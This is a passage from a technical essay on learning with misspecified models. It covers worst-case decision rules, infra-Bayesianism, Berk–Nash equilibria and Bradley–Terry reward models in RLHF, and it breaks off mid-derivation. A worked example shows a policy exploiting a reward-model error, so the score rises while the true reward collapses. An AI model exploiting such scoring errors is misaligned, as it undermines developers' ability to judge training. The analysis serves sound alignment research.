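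Someone with several candidate models can penalize the adversary's choice of $Q$ by its distance to the nearest one, $\lambda\min_\theta\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)$. As λ grows, this approaches the worst case over the candidates alone, which someone would use if they believed one of the candidates was exactly right. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) provides axioms for a criterion of this general type. Its decision-maker has a collection of substantively motivated models but regards them all as simplifications, and therefore misspecified.

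Axioms can show that such preferences are coherent, but they don't determine which models to include. If the shop included every exponential distribution, the adversary could pick one with an enormous mean without incurring a penalty. The shop would first have to use its data to narrow the collection.

### Infra-Bayesianism

The methods so far choose a single action, whereas infra-Bayesianism applies worst-case reasoning to a learner who keeps acting and learning. The podcast AXRP (2021) credits the work to Alex Appel and Vanessa Kosoy. Their *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, written under the names Diffractor and Vanessa, presents it as a solution to the problem of a prior that excludes the truth.

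In an ordinary prior, each hypothesis assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. With prior weights $w_h$ on sets $C_h$, the learner chooses the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_h w_h\,\min_{P\in C_h}\mathbb{E}_{P,\pi}[\text{payoff}].$$

Suppose someone can bet 1 unit at even money on each toss in a long sequence. The even-numbered tosses come from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. An opponent who knows the learner's beliefs decides the odd-numbered ones. A Bayesian bets on an odd toss whenever her forecast differs from 50%, and the opponent can make her lose every time. Even if she bets on heads at every even toss, she loses an average of 0.4 per toss. An infra-Bayesian can include the hypothesis "even tosses land heads 60% of the time, and odd tosses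 could do anything". Under this hypothesis, the best policy is to bet on heads at even tosses and skip the odd ones, which gains an average of 0.1 per toss.

The guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the reward a learner gets and the reward the best policy would have got. If the truth belongs to some $C_h$ with positive weight, and the hypotheses are learnable, the learner's long-run average reward will be at least about what the best policy for $C_h$ could guarantee. The hypotheses may not be learnable if the environment contains traps, which are mistakes the learner can't undo. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel now recommend as an introduction, covers regret, traps and learnability before generalising them to sets.

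If the learner conditioned every distribution in a set on the data and then planned for the new worst case, she might abandon a plan that she had good reason to adopt. To prevent this, the infra-Bayesian update also keeps track of the probability each distribution assigned to the observed data and the reward the plan would have received if events had gone differently.

This weakens the requirement that the prior contain the truth, but doesn't remove it. At least one hypothesis still has to be a correct partial description, and it has to be specific enough to be useful. The hypothesis that anything could happen is always correct, but in the betting example it guarantees a payoff of only zero.

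### Objections to worst-case reasoning

The main objection to all these methods is that they ignore how plausible the worst case is. The gambler described earlier, who assumed only that a coin's chance of heads lay between 45% and 75%, refused to bet on heads. She would refuse even if she thought 60% a thousand times more likely than 45%. A critic would say that she should put a prior on the range and bet. Her best reply is that she doesn't trust any prior she could write down, which is reasonable if she has no idea which values are more likely, but less so if she has a lot of experience with coins.

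Kuhn and co-authors support the worst-case criterion with evidence that people dislike unknown probabilities. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, many people prefer to bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls rather than on one with an unknown mixture. Later studies found similar preferences in financial and insurance markets, and even in rhesus macaques. But evidence that these preferences are common doesn't show that people ought to choose this way.

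Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg that a person can remove the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on. Her chance of winning is then 50%, whatever the urn contains. A worst-case reasoner agrees only if she assumes that the adversary fills the urn before the toss, because an adversary who fills it afterwards can make her lose for certain. In Ellsberg's experiment the balls are already in the urn, so a person who assumes that the adversary moves after the toss is wrong and turns down a fair bet.

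## What happens when the learner's own actions shape its data?

Many learners' actions determine what they observe. A shop, for example, finds out how many people will pay a given price only by charging it. In Ellsberg's experiment, by contrast, the balls in the urn stay the same whatever the person bets.

When the model family excludes the truth, a learner who chooses the inputs also affects which model is closest. In the first section's example, the best straight line through a parabola had slope 1 for inputs between 0 and 1, and slope 3 for inputs between 1 and 2. The KL-closest model was fixed when the data came from one unchanging distribution. It is no longer fixed if the learner chooses inputs based on the line she currently believes in, because her belief determines her action, the action determines the data, and the data can make a different model the closest. If the family contained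 the truth, the true model would be among the closest whatever she did.

### A firm that can't settle on a price

*Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) showed that a learner whose actions shape its data may never converge if its model family excludes the truth. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) describes Nyarko's example, in which a monopolist chooses between two prices and considers two demand curves, neither of them true.

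Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give numbers for a similar firm, which can charge 2 or 10 and has no costs. It assumes that average sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, and it allows only a limited range of lines. Two of those lines are enough to produce Nyarko's cycle:

| | Average sales at price 2 | Average sales at price 10 | Revenue at 2 and at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
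| Truth | 34 | 2 | 68 and 20 |
| Curve A: 40 − 3 × price | 34 | 10 | 68 and 100 |
| Curve B: 37 − 3.5 × price | 30 | 2 | 60 and 20 |

Whichever curve the firm believes, its sales favor the other one. If it believes curve A, it charges 10 and sells about 2 units, as curve B predicts. If it believes curve B, it charges 2 and sells about 34, as curve A predicts.

Suppose actual sales vary around their average with variance 1, as the firm assumes. Each period at price 2 then raises the log odds of curve A by an average of 4²/2 = 8, and each period at price 10 lowers them by an average of 8²/2 = 32. The firm charges 10 if it gives curve A a probability above 5/9, and 2 if the probability is lower. If every change equals its average, a firm that starts at even odds charges 2, and the log odds rise to 8. Now 99.97% sure of curve A, it charges 10, and the log odds drop to −24. Three periods at price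 2 bring them back to zero, and the cycle starts again.

The firm charges the high price in one period out of five and earns an average of 58.4, although it could earn 68 by always charging 2. Charging 2 is optimal under curve B, but the firm can't keep believing curve B, because curve A fits better whenever the firm charges 2.

### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo define the resting points of this kind of learning. Suppose a single learner chooses an action x, and the outcome y follows the true distribution Q(·|x). Her model family consists of distributions $Q_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$. If σ(x) is the share of the time she takes action x, the KL divergence of model θ is an average over her actions:

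$$K(\theta,\sigma)=\sum_x\sigma(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{Q(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{Q(Y\mid x)}{Q_\theta(Y\mid x)}\right]$$

Let Θ(σ) be the set of models that minimise this. The strategy σ is a *Berk–Nash equilibrium* if there is a belief μ such that

1. μ puts all its weight on Θ(σ), and
2. every action with σ(x) > 0 maximises the expected payoff under μ.

With several players, each has her own model family and belief, and the true distribution of her outcomes also depends on what the others do.

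A Nash equilibrium has the same second condition, but requires each player's beliefs about outcomes to be correct, not just the closest available. The two equilibria coincide if every player's family contains the truth and the data determine the distribution of outcomes for every action, including actions nobody takes. If the data don't determine these distributions for untried actions, a Berk–Nash equilibrium in a correct family is a self-confirming equilibrium. For example, a diner who wrongly thinks a good restaurant is bad may never eat there, and so never find out. In a misspecified family, a player's beliefs can be wrong even about the outcomes of actions she takes every day.

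The two-curve firm has no equilibrium in which it always charges the same price. It does have an equilibrium in which it charges 10 a fifth of the time. At that frequency the two curves fit equally well, and assigning probability 5/9 to curve A makes the firm indifferent between the prices.

Esponda and Pouzo's own firm considers every line with an intercept between 33 and 40 and a slope between 3 and 3.5. This range excludes the line through the true averages, which has intercept 42 and slope 4. In the only equilibrium, the firm charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and believes that average sales are 40 − 3.33 × price. It therefore expects sales of 33.3 at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, while the true averages are 34 and 2. On average, the firm earns the 66.7 per period it expects, because fitting the slope makes the errors in revenue cancel. Its average sales are slightly above its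 forecast, at 33.1 units per period instead of 32.6.

An equilibrium always exists when there are finitely many actions and outcomes, provided that any model that rules out a possible outcome has close neighbours in the family that allow it. Without that second condition, an equilibrium may not exist, as an example from Esponda and Pouzo shows. A learner chooses between action A, which truly succeeds with probability 1/4, and action B, which succeeds with probability 3/4. She has two models. The first gives probabilities of 0 for A and 3/4 for B, and leads her to choose A. The second gives 1/4 for both, and leads her to choose B. If she only ever chooses B, the first model fits perfectly, so she should switch to A. But if she ever succeeds with A, the first model is ruled out and she should switch to B.

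### How the error reaches the decision

Some wrong model families still lead to the right action. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a person faces a progressive tax but believes the marginal rate is constant. If she fits a line with an intercept, she learns the correct average marginal rate at the effort she chooses, so she works the right amount. If she assumes tax is proportional to income, she learns the average rate, which is lower, and works too much. For example, with a tax of z²/4 on income z and an effort cost of x²/2, where effort x produces average income x, the proportional assumption leads her to choose an effort of 0.80 when the best is 0.67.

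Another example comes from a story by Tversky and Kahneman. An instructor sees a student's first performance, praises or criticises it, and then sees a second. The two performances are independent, so the feedback has no effect, but the instructor doesn't allow for regression to the mean. She criticises mostly weak performances, which tend to be followed by better ones, so she concludes that criticism works and criticises more.

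Suppose performances have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an instructor who criticises a performance s points above average loses 2s in reputation. In equilibrium she criticises 81% of students, when she should criticise only the half who perform below average. She believes that criticism raises the next score by 0.33 and praise lowers it by 1.43. If she had given praise and criticism at random, she would have correctly learned that neither has any effect, even with the same wrong model.

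### An overconfident worker

Learning can also lead someone away from a correct belief. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack showed this in 2018 for an agent who overrates his own ability and never questions that estimate. Esponda and colleagues describe an application in which a worker learns about a coworker's ability from their joint output and decides how much work to delegate to her.

Suppose average output is

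$$a+b-0.1(e-b)^2,$$

where a is the worker's ability, b is his colleague's, and e is how much he delegates. The best amount to delegate equals b. His true ability is 5, but he is certain that it is 7.1. Hers is 10, and he considers values from 5 to 14.

He begins with the right opinion of her and delegates 10. Output averages 15.0 instead of the 17.1 he expected. Since he doesn't doubt himself, he blames her and delegates less. This lowers output further, and he blames her for that too. If he keeps each choice for a long time and then re-estimates her ability from the latest results, the process goes like this:

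| | His estimate of her ability, and amount delegated | Output he expects | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.0 | 17.1 | 15.0 |
| Second round | 8.2 | 15.3 | 14.7 |
| Third round | 7.6 | 14.7 | 14.4 |
| Limit | 7.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

In the limit his expectation is exactly right, so he has no reason to change anything. He underrates his colleague by 3 points, more than he overrates himself, and learning has reduced the pair's output by 0.9 units. If he overrated himself by more than 2.5, his estimate of his colleague would not settle in this way but would fall to 5, the lowest value he considers.

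An underconfident worker does much better. If he thinks his ability is 2.9, he ends up overrating his colleague by 1.8, for a loss of only 0.3. He first gives her too much credit for the surprisingly high output, but he then delegates too much, which lowers output and partly corrects his mistake. Heidhues and co-authors found that this asymmetry holds in general. They also found that an overconfident agent ends up further from the best action when mistakes do more damage. In the example, halving the penalty on bad delegation reduces the overconfident worker's final error from 3 to 2.4.

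### Does behaviour settle down?

Esponda and Pouzo proved that if players' behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't imply that behaviour will converge. They add small random disturbances to the payoffs, so that a player can appear to mix between actions while always choosing the one that looks best.

Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, worked out the long-run actions and beliefs of a learner who considers only two models, without requiring that they converge. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) proved convergence for continuous actions when a single number summarises the learner's belief. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto took a more general approach by following the frequency of actions instead of the actions themselves. After t periods, the next action changes the frequencies by

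$$\sigma_{t+1}-\sigma_t=\frac{1}{t+1}\left(\mathbf{1}_{x_{t+1}}-\sigma_t\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_x$ is the strategy of always choosing x. They show that the posterior concentrates on models that are nearly closest given the frequencies so far, whether or not those frequencies converge. The past frequencies therefore almost determine the next action, and in the long run they follow the equation

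$$\frac{d\sigma}{ds}=r-\sigma,$$

where r is any mixture of actions that are optimal under some belief on Θ(σ), and s grows like the logarithm of time.

If the two-curve firm has charged 10 less than a fifth of the time, curve A is closest, so it charges 10 and the share rises. If the share is above a fifth, curve B is closest, so it charges 2 and the share falls. The share therefore settles at a fifth, though the price keeps switching. The firm's belief doesn't settle at the 5/9 that supports the Berk–Nash equilibrium. The firm is nearly certain of curve A when it charges 10, and usually nearly certain of curve B when it charges 2. Esponda and colleagues therefore use a weaker definition of equilibrium for frequencies, in which a different belief can support each action.

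Even the frequencies of the learner's actions may not converge. In one of their examples, a learner has three actions, each of which makes a different outcome more likely, but she thinks her actions have no influence. The more often she takes the first action, the more the second appeals to her. The second leads her to the third, and the third back to the first. In the only equilibrium, she takes each action a third of the time, but this equilibrium is unstable, and the frequencies almost surely cycle forever. Each new action changes the frequencies less than the one before, so every cycle takes several times as long as the last, and an observer could easily mistake part of a cycle for convergence.

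Behaviour can cycle only if taking an action makes it less attractive. Esponda and colleagues show that behaviour almost surely converges to a single action when each action strengthens the belief that led to it, the family has one parameter, and each possible resting point is strictly optimal. Their examples include the overconfident worker and a buyer who overlooks why sellers accept her offers.

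Suppose the buyer bids for goods from sellers whose asking prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each good is worth 0.4 more to her than the seller asks, but she thinks value and asking price are unrelated, and she learns a good's value only if she buys it. The average good is worth 0.9, so she might start by bidding 0.45. The goods she buys at that bid are worth only 0.625 on average, so she lowers her bid to 0.31 and gets goods worth even less. Her bid converges to 0.27, although the best bid is 0.40. If she could also see the value of the goods she failed to buy, she would keep bidding 0.45 and, even with the same wrong model, earn 11% more than she does at 0.27.

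When there are several resting points, we also need to know which ones can last. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) found that being optimal for some belief over the closest models is not enough to make an action a possible long-run outcome. If the tied models predict different results for that action, the posterior keeps swinging between them, as it did with the 25% and 75% coins, and will eventually favour a model under which another action is better. But if an action is the only best choice under every belief over the tied models, then for any probability below one, some initial beliefs make it the long-run outcome with at least that probability.

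### Small errors with large effects

In these examples, a small misspecification usually causes a small mistake. *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2019) showed that it can cause a large one when people learn from each other. In the paper's model, people get some private information at the start and then learn only from other people's actions. If they are even slightly wrong about other people's tastes, they can all become certain of the same false conclusion, whatever the truth is.

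In a simplified example, a product has a quality between 0 and 1, and each person buys it if she thinks its quality exceeds her threshold. Thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if everybody thinks the quality is 0.30, 30% of people buy. But everybody slightly overestimates how picky others are, and believes a quality of q would lead only a fraction 0.99q of people to buy. When they see 30% buy, they conclude that the quality is about 0.303. Then 30.3% buy, and the estimate rises again. After about 120 rounds, everybody believes the quality is 1.

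The error accumulates because people base their beliefs only on other people's behaviour. If people regularly tested the product themselves and gave those tests enough weight, a 1% mistake about tastes would do little harm.

### Worrying in proportion to the misfit

All these learners trust their family completely, however badly it fits. The previous section described decision-makers who don't, but their level of caution was fixed in advance. In Giacomo Lanzani's *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (2025), the learner's caution depends on how well her models have explained the data. She keeps a posterior $\Pi_t$ over the family and chooses the action with the highest value of

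$$\int\min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{payoff}]+\frac{1}{\lambda_t}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta)\right\}d\Pi_t(\theta).$$

The learner's concern $\lambda_t$ rises with the gap in log-likelihood between the best unrestricted description of the data and the best model in the family. If the concern is proportional to the average gap per observation, it fades when the family contains the truth, and she ends up maximising ordinary expected payoff. If the family fits badly, the concern settles at a positive level or keeps fluctuating. A learner who reacts more strongly than this to unexplained evidence can end up planning for the worst case.

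For the two-curve firm, the formula subtracts λx²/2 from the expected revenue at price x, which is 50λ at the high price and only 2λ at the low price. Even a firm that is certain of curve A then charges 10 only while λ is below 2/3. If λ equals the average gap, the firm charges 10 in about one period out of 48, instead of one in five, and its average revenue rises from 58.4 to 67.0. The firm still cycles between the two prices, because a bad period at the high price raises its concern, and a long run of accurate forecasts at the low price then lowers that concern until the firm tries the high price again. Lanzani shows that such cycles arise naturally when concern responds to the data, and relates them to evidence on monetary policy.

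The overconfident worker would get no such help. His model fits perfectly at the amount he has settled on delegating, so his concern would disappear while he kept losing 0.9 units of output. To discover the mistake, he would have to delegate 10 again for a while, because his model predicts an output of 13.2 at that level and he would get 15.

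## What does a reward model learn when human preferences do not fit it?

The firm in the previous section couldn't settle on a demand curve because the best-fitting curve depended on the price it charged. Similarly, when human preferences don't fit a reward model, the best-fitting scores depend on which responses the developer asks people to compare.

Developers fit reward models to people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the scores determine people's choices as follows:

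$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A lead of 0.85 means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 70% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Adding the same number to every score for a prompt changes nothing, so only differences between scores have a meaning. The developer chooses r to minimise the average log loss, $-\log\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, where $y^+$ is the response that the person preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains a language model to produce responses with high scores. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, relies on the same assumption but skips the separate reward model.)

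### Testing the assumption

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that people prefer A to B are $e^{r_A-r_B}$. If we multiply the odds around a cycle of items, the scores cancel:

$$\text{odds}(A\succ B)\times\text{odds}(B\succ C)\times\text{odds}(C\succ A)=1$$

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* proves the converse. If the odds multiply to 1 around every cycle, and chains of comparisons connect all the items, then some set of scores reproduces every preference probability exactly. One item's score can be fixed at zero, and any other item's score is then the sum of the log odds along a chain from that item to the fixed one. The cycle condition guarantees that every such chain gives the same total.

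Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 in both cases, so for any scores to fit, the odds of A over C must be 49 to 9, or about 84%. If people actually prefer A to C only 70% of the time, no scores fit, even though the majority preferences are consistent with each other.

Scores can also fit people's preferences perfectly and still misstate quality. For example, people might favour concise answers whatever their quality. If this adds a fixed bonus for concision to each answer's score, the odds still multiply to 1, and the reward model learns quality plus the bonus.

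Training data for language models often contain only two responses per prompt, which leaves no cycle to check. Pukdee and colleagues offer a condition on how the data arose instead. Suppose that, for each prompt, the preferred response comes from a distribution $p_+$ and the rejected one independently from another distribution, $p_-$. The odds of y over y′ are then

$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)},$$

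so the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, with $r(y)=\log\big(p_+(y)/p_-(y)\big)$. They warn that the model may be wrong if somebody produced the preferred responses by editing the rejected ones, because the two are then far from independent. But dependence doesn't prove a misfit. If people compare only A with B and B with C, winners and losers are dependent, yet there is no cycle and some scores always fit.

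### What the fit converges to

Pukdee and colleagues prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model is a KL projection. Suppose a share w of all comparisons are between y and y′, people prefer y with probability ω, and the model predicts p. This pair then contributes

$$w\,[-\omega\log p-(1-\omega)\log(1-p)]$$

to the expected loss. As with the coins in the first section, the bracket differs from a KL divergence only by an entropy that the scores can't change. With unlimited data, fitting therefore minimises

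$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big).$$

This is the KL-closest reward model, with each pair weighted by how often people compare it. Setting the derivative for each score to zero gives

$$\sum_j w_{ij}\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\omega_{ij}.$$

The fitted model thus predicts the right total number of wins for every item, but it can be wrong about every individual pair.

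Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model cannot fit these preferences, because it requires the odds around the cycle to multiply to 1, and here they multiply to 12.7. If people compare each pair equally often, every item wins half its comparisons, so maximum likelihood gives all three the same score and the model predicts 50% for every pair.

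Now suppose people compare C with A three times as often as the other pairs. B's equation is σ(r_B − r_A) + σ(r_B − r_C) = 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, which puts B's score halfway between the other two. If C leads B by d, and B leads A by d, then C's equation is

$$\sigma(d)+3\,\sigma(2d)=0.3+3\times0.7=2.4.$$

The solution is d = 0.232, so the fit ranks C first, then B, then A, with C ahead of A by 0.46.

| | People's choices | Fit with equal counts | Fit with extra C–A comparisons |
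|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 50% | 44% |
| B over C | 70% | 50% | 44% |
| C over A | 70% | 50% | 61% |

Extra comparisons of A with B would have put A first instead, and extra comparisons of B with C would have put B first. So whoever chooses which pairs to label also determines which item ranks first, even if every labeler answers honestly. If the preferences fit the model, extra comparisons of one pair would only make the estimates more precise.

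Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection in a synthetic experiment with 16 items. They began with preferences that fitted a known set of scores, then added preference cycles that left each item's total number of wins unchanged. By the equation above, the best-fitting scores also stayed the same. They trained a small neural network on samples from both versions:

| | Error in scores, 128 comparisons | Error in scores, 131,072 comparisons | Error in probabilities, 128 comparisons | Error in probabilities, 131,072 comparisons |
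|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences fit the model | 0.24 | 0.10 | 6.9 points | 2.8 points |
| With added cycles | 0.25 | 0.07 | 10.2 points | 6.6 points |

The scores approached the same target with and without cycles, but the probabilities stayed further from the truth with cycles. The added cycles were designed not to move the target, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often a misfit changes the ranking.

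### When people disagree

A reward model may fit badly because the comparisons come from people who want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model. It includes who made the judgement, what instructions they had, and momentary errors.

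They prove that if people compare all pairs equally often and the scores can take any values, the fitted scores rank items by *Borda count*, which is the average probability that people prefer an item to another item. This follows from the equation for total wins because, with equal counts, predicted wins are the same increasing function of the score for every item. The result depends on equal counts, since all three items in the 70% cycle have the same Borda count, but the extra C–A comparisons put C first.

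Borda count does not account for how strongly people hold their preferences. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grants and 20% gain 10, the average effect is a gain of 1.2 units. But the grant information loses four out of five comparisons, so its score is 1.39 lower than the alternative's.

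If the low-income students gained 3 instead of 10, the average user would lose 0.2. The comparisons would be the same, so no method could tell from them whether to include the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, with hidden context, comparisons alone can't always reveal which option has the higher average value. If the developer collected numerical ratings instead, least squares would recover the averages, provided people used the same scale. Comparisons do give the right order if the hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every item.

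Borda count can also contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank A above B above C, and 40% rank B above C above A. The majority prefers A to both B and C, but A wins only 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 70% because everybody prefers it to C. The fitted reward model puts B ahead of A by 0.31. Without the comparisons involving C, it would put A ahead of B by 0.41. Including a response that nobody ranks first can therefore change which of the others scores highest.

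The 60% can exploit this. If they falsely say they prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

They also studied a real data set, HH-RLHF, in which raters chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

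| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A response that is very helpful but also harmful should get a wide distribution. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of the distribution lowered the rate of preferring harmful answers to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness. Ranking by the average of the same distributions gave a rate of 32.1%, worse than the ordinary reward model, so the improvement came from using the bottom 1% and not from learning distributions alone.

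### How much average welfare can be lost?

In the grant example, each person always picks the option she prefers. Real people are less consistent, and they probably make fewer mistakes when they care more, so comparisons can contain some information about the strength of preferences. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each user follows her own Bradley–Terry model, with a parameter β that is higher when choices are more consistent. They define a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method learns. (A policy is a rule for choosing responses, such as a trained language model.)

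For example, suppose β = 10, so that a user prefers A to B with probability σ(10(u_A − u_B)). Suppose also that 10% of users value A at 1 and B at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and B at 0.025. The 10% almost always choose A, and the rest choose B 56% of the time. B therefore wins 50.6% of comparisons, and the reward model scores it higher. But the average utility of B is 0.0225, less than a quarter of A's 0.1. Each minority user's preference is 40 times as strong, but it can only raise their probability of choosing A from one half to one.

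Gölz and colleagues find that RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about β. When developers also penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point, as they usually do, the distortion can grow exponentially with β or even be unlimited, depending on how they select the pairs.

An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, instead of assigning scores. Its distortion is about β/2 however the developer selects the pairs, which is the best possible. For the 70% cycle, its policy produces A, B and C a third of the time each, even if people compared C with A more often than the other pairs.

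These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare users of a typical chatbot lose. Even the best method's guarantee gets weaker as people become more consistent, because a very consistent person's choices reveal little about how strong her preferences are.

### When people don't look closely

People who agree about everything can still produce comparisons that don't fit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* models each choice as

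$$\text{log odds}=\eta+\beta\,\Delta,$$

where Δ is the difference in value that the person would see after careful thought, β ≥ 0 is the attention that the comparison gets, and η is a default, such as a preference for the response on the left. (This β varies between pairs, unlike the β of Gölz and colleagues.) If β is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the fitted scores are simply the true values multiplied by β.

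But some differences are easier to notice than others. Suppose the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. C is obviously worse than B, perhaps because it is badly written. A's advantages over B and C are harder to see, perhaps because they concern a subtle error. In the paper's example, the log odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C. With ε = 0.4, people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted model scores B 0.12 higher than A.

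These percentages closely resemble those from the divided population, where people preferred A to B and A to C 60% of the time, and B to C every time. But a large minority of the divided population really prefers B to A, whereas here everybody would prefer A on reflection, so the developer might want different policies in the two cases.

More data or a more flexible network wouldn't remove this ambiguity. The paper proves that, if defaults can take any value, every set of true values is consistent with the data. Even if there are no defaults, the data fit any set of values that agrees with each pair's majority. So if reviewers split evenly between two pieces of code, the reward model gives them equal scores, whether they are equally good or one has a security flaw that the reviewers missed.

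The paper suggests recording how long people take to decide. It analyses an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The average decision took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when they differed most in closeness. Response times therefore carried information about the size of the difference that the choices didn't. But the participants could see the bars, whereas someone comparing two programs may overlook a security flaw in one and take just as long as if the programs were equally good. The experiment therefore doesn't show that response times would reveal the flaw.

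### How badly do real preferences fit?

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* applied the cycle test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The items are the language models, not their individual responses, so each pair has many votes. The paper excluded ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

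Any set of log odds splits into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic part that they can't. Random variation in the votes produces some cyclic part even when the Bradley–Terry model is true, so the paper compares the real votes with votes simulated from the fitted model. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total in the real data, against an average of 2.5% in the simulations. If the model were true, a share this large would occur about 8 times in 1,000.

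The misfit was real but small. After a rough correction for noise, it was 0.0013 bits per comparison, or 0.0009 in the natural-log units of earlier sections. The misfit of the 70% cycle with equal counts is about 90 times as large, at 0.082 in the same units. The evidence for misfit was weaker when ties counted as half a win for each side (p = 0.06 on the same pairs). Combining votes from many people and prompts can create cycles that no individual has, or cancel cycles that exist on particular prompts, so we can't infer from this result how well the model fits comparisons of individual responses.

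A small misfit also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. If all the log odds in the attention example were a tenth as large, people would prefer A to B and A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 55% of the time. The misfit would be about 0.0006, less than the estimate for Chatbot Arena, but the fitted model would still rank B above A.

*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) recommends defining the ranking directly in terms of the probabilities that one item beats another. Any machine learning method can estimate these probabilities, with a correction for its errors. One of the paper's definitions is a Bradley–Terry projection that weights all pairs equally, so the 70% cycle always produces a three-way tie. Others are Borda count and *rank centrality*. In rank centrality, a hypothetical person repeatedly switches from her current item to another,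 chosen in proportion to its chance of beating the current one. An item's score is the share of time she spends on it in the long run.

For the divided population, rank centrality gives A 43%, B 35% and C 22%, so it ranks A first, whereas Borda count ranks B first. Frauen and colleagues accept that no ranking method is best by every standard. Their approach makes the developer choose a standard explicitly, instead of letting the log loss and the choice of pairs determine it.

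### From a small error to a bad policy

Errors matter more in a reward model than in a ranking of language models, which can still be useful with a few mistakes near the bottom. The developer trains a policy to find the responses that the reward model scores highest, and some of these may have high scores only because of an error.

Suppose there is a true reward, and a prompt has 1,000 possible responses, all equally common in the training data. The reward model scores 999 of them exactly right, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last response has a true reward of 0, but the model scores it 2. The average error is 0.002, but a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response picks this one every time, so its regret is 1, the largest possible.

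The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy helps only if it is strong enough. If the penalty is λ times the KL divergence from a starting policy that picks responses uniformly at random, the best policy chooses each response with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\lambda}$.

| Penalty λ | Share of worthless responses | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
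| No training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 1.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 2.00 | 0.004 |

As the penalty gets weaker, the average score keeps rising, but the true reward rises slightly and then collapses. A developer who watches only the score would think training was going well.

Errors in a reward model do little or no harm in some cases. If every score is within ε of the true reward, the true reward of the highest-scoring response is at most 2ε below the best available. If the scores put all the responses in the right order, the highest-scoring response is the best one, even if the scale is badly wrong. Fitting to comparisons guarantees neither condition, because it controls only an average error over the pairs that people compared.

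An average error is enough if the policy stays close to the training data. Let D(y) be the share of response y in the data and π(y) the probability that the policy produces it. Define

$$C(\pi)=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{D(y)}.$$

This is 1 for a policy that copies the data, and 1,000 for one that always gives the same response out of the 1,000. If e is the reward model's error, shifted so that its average over the data is zero, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

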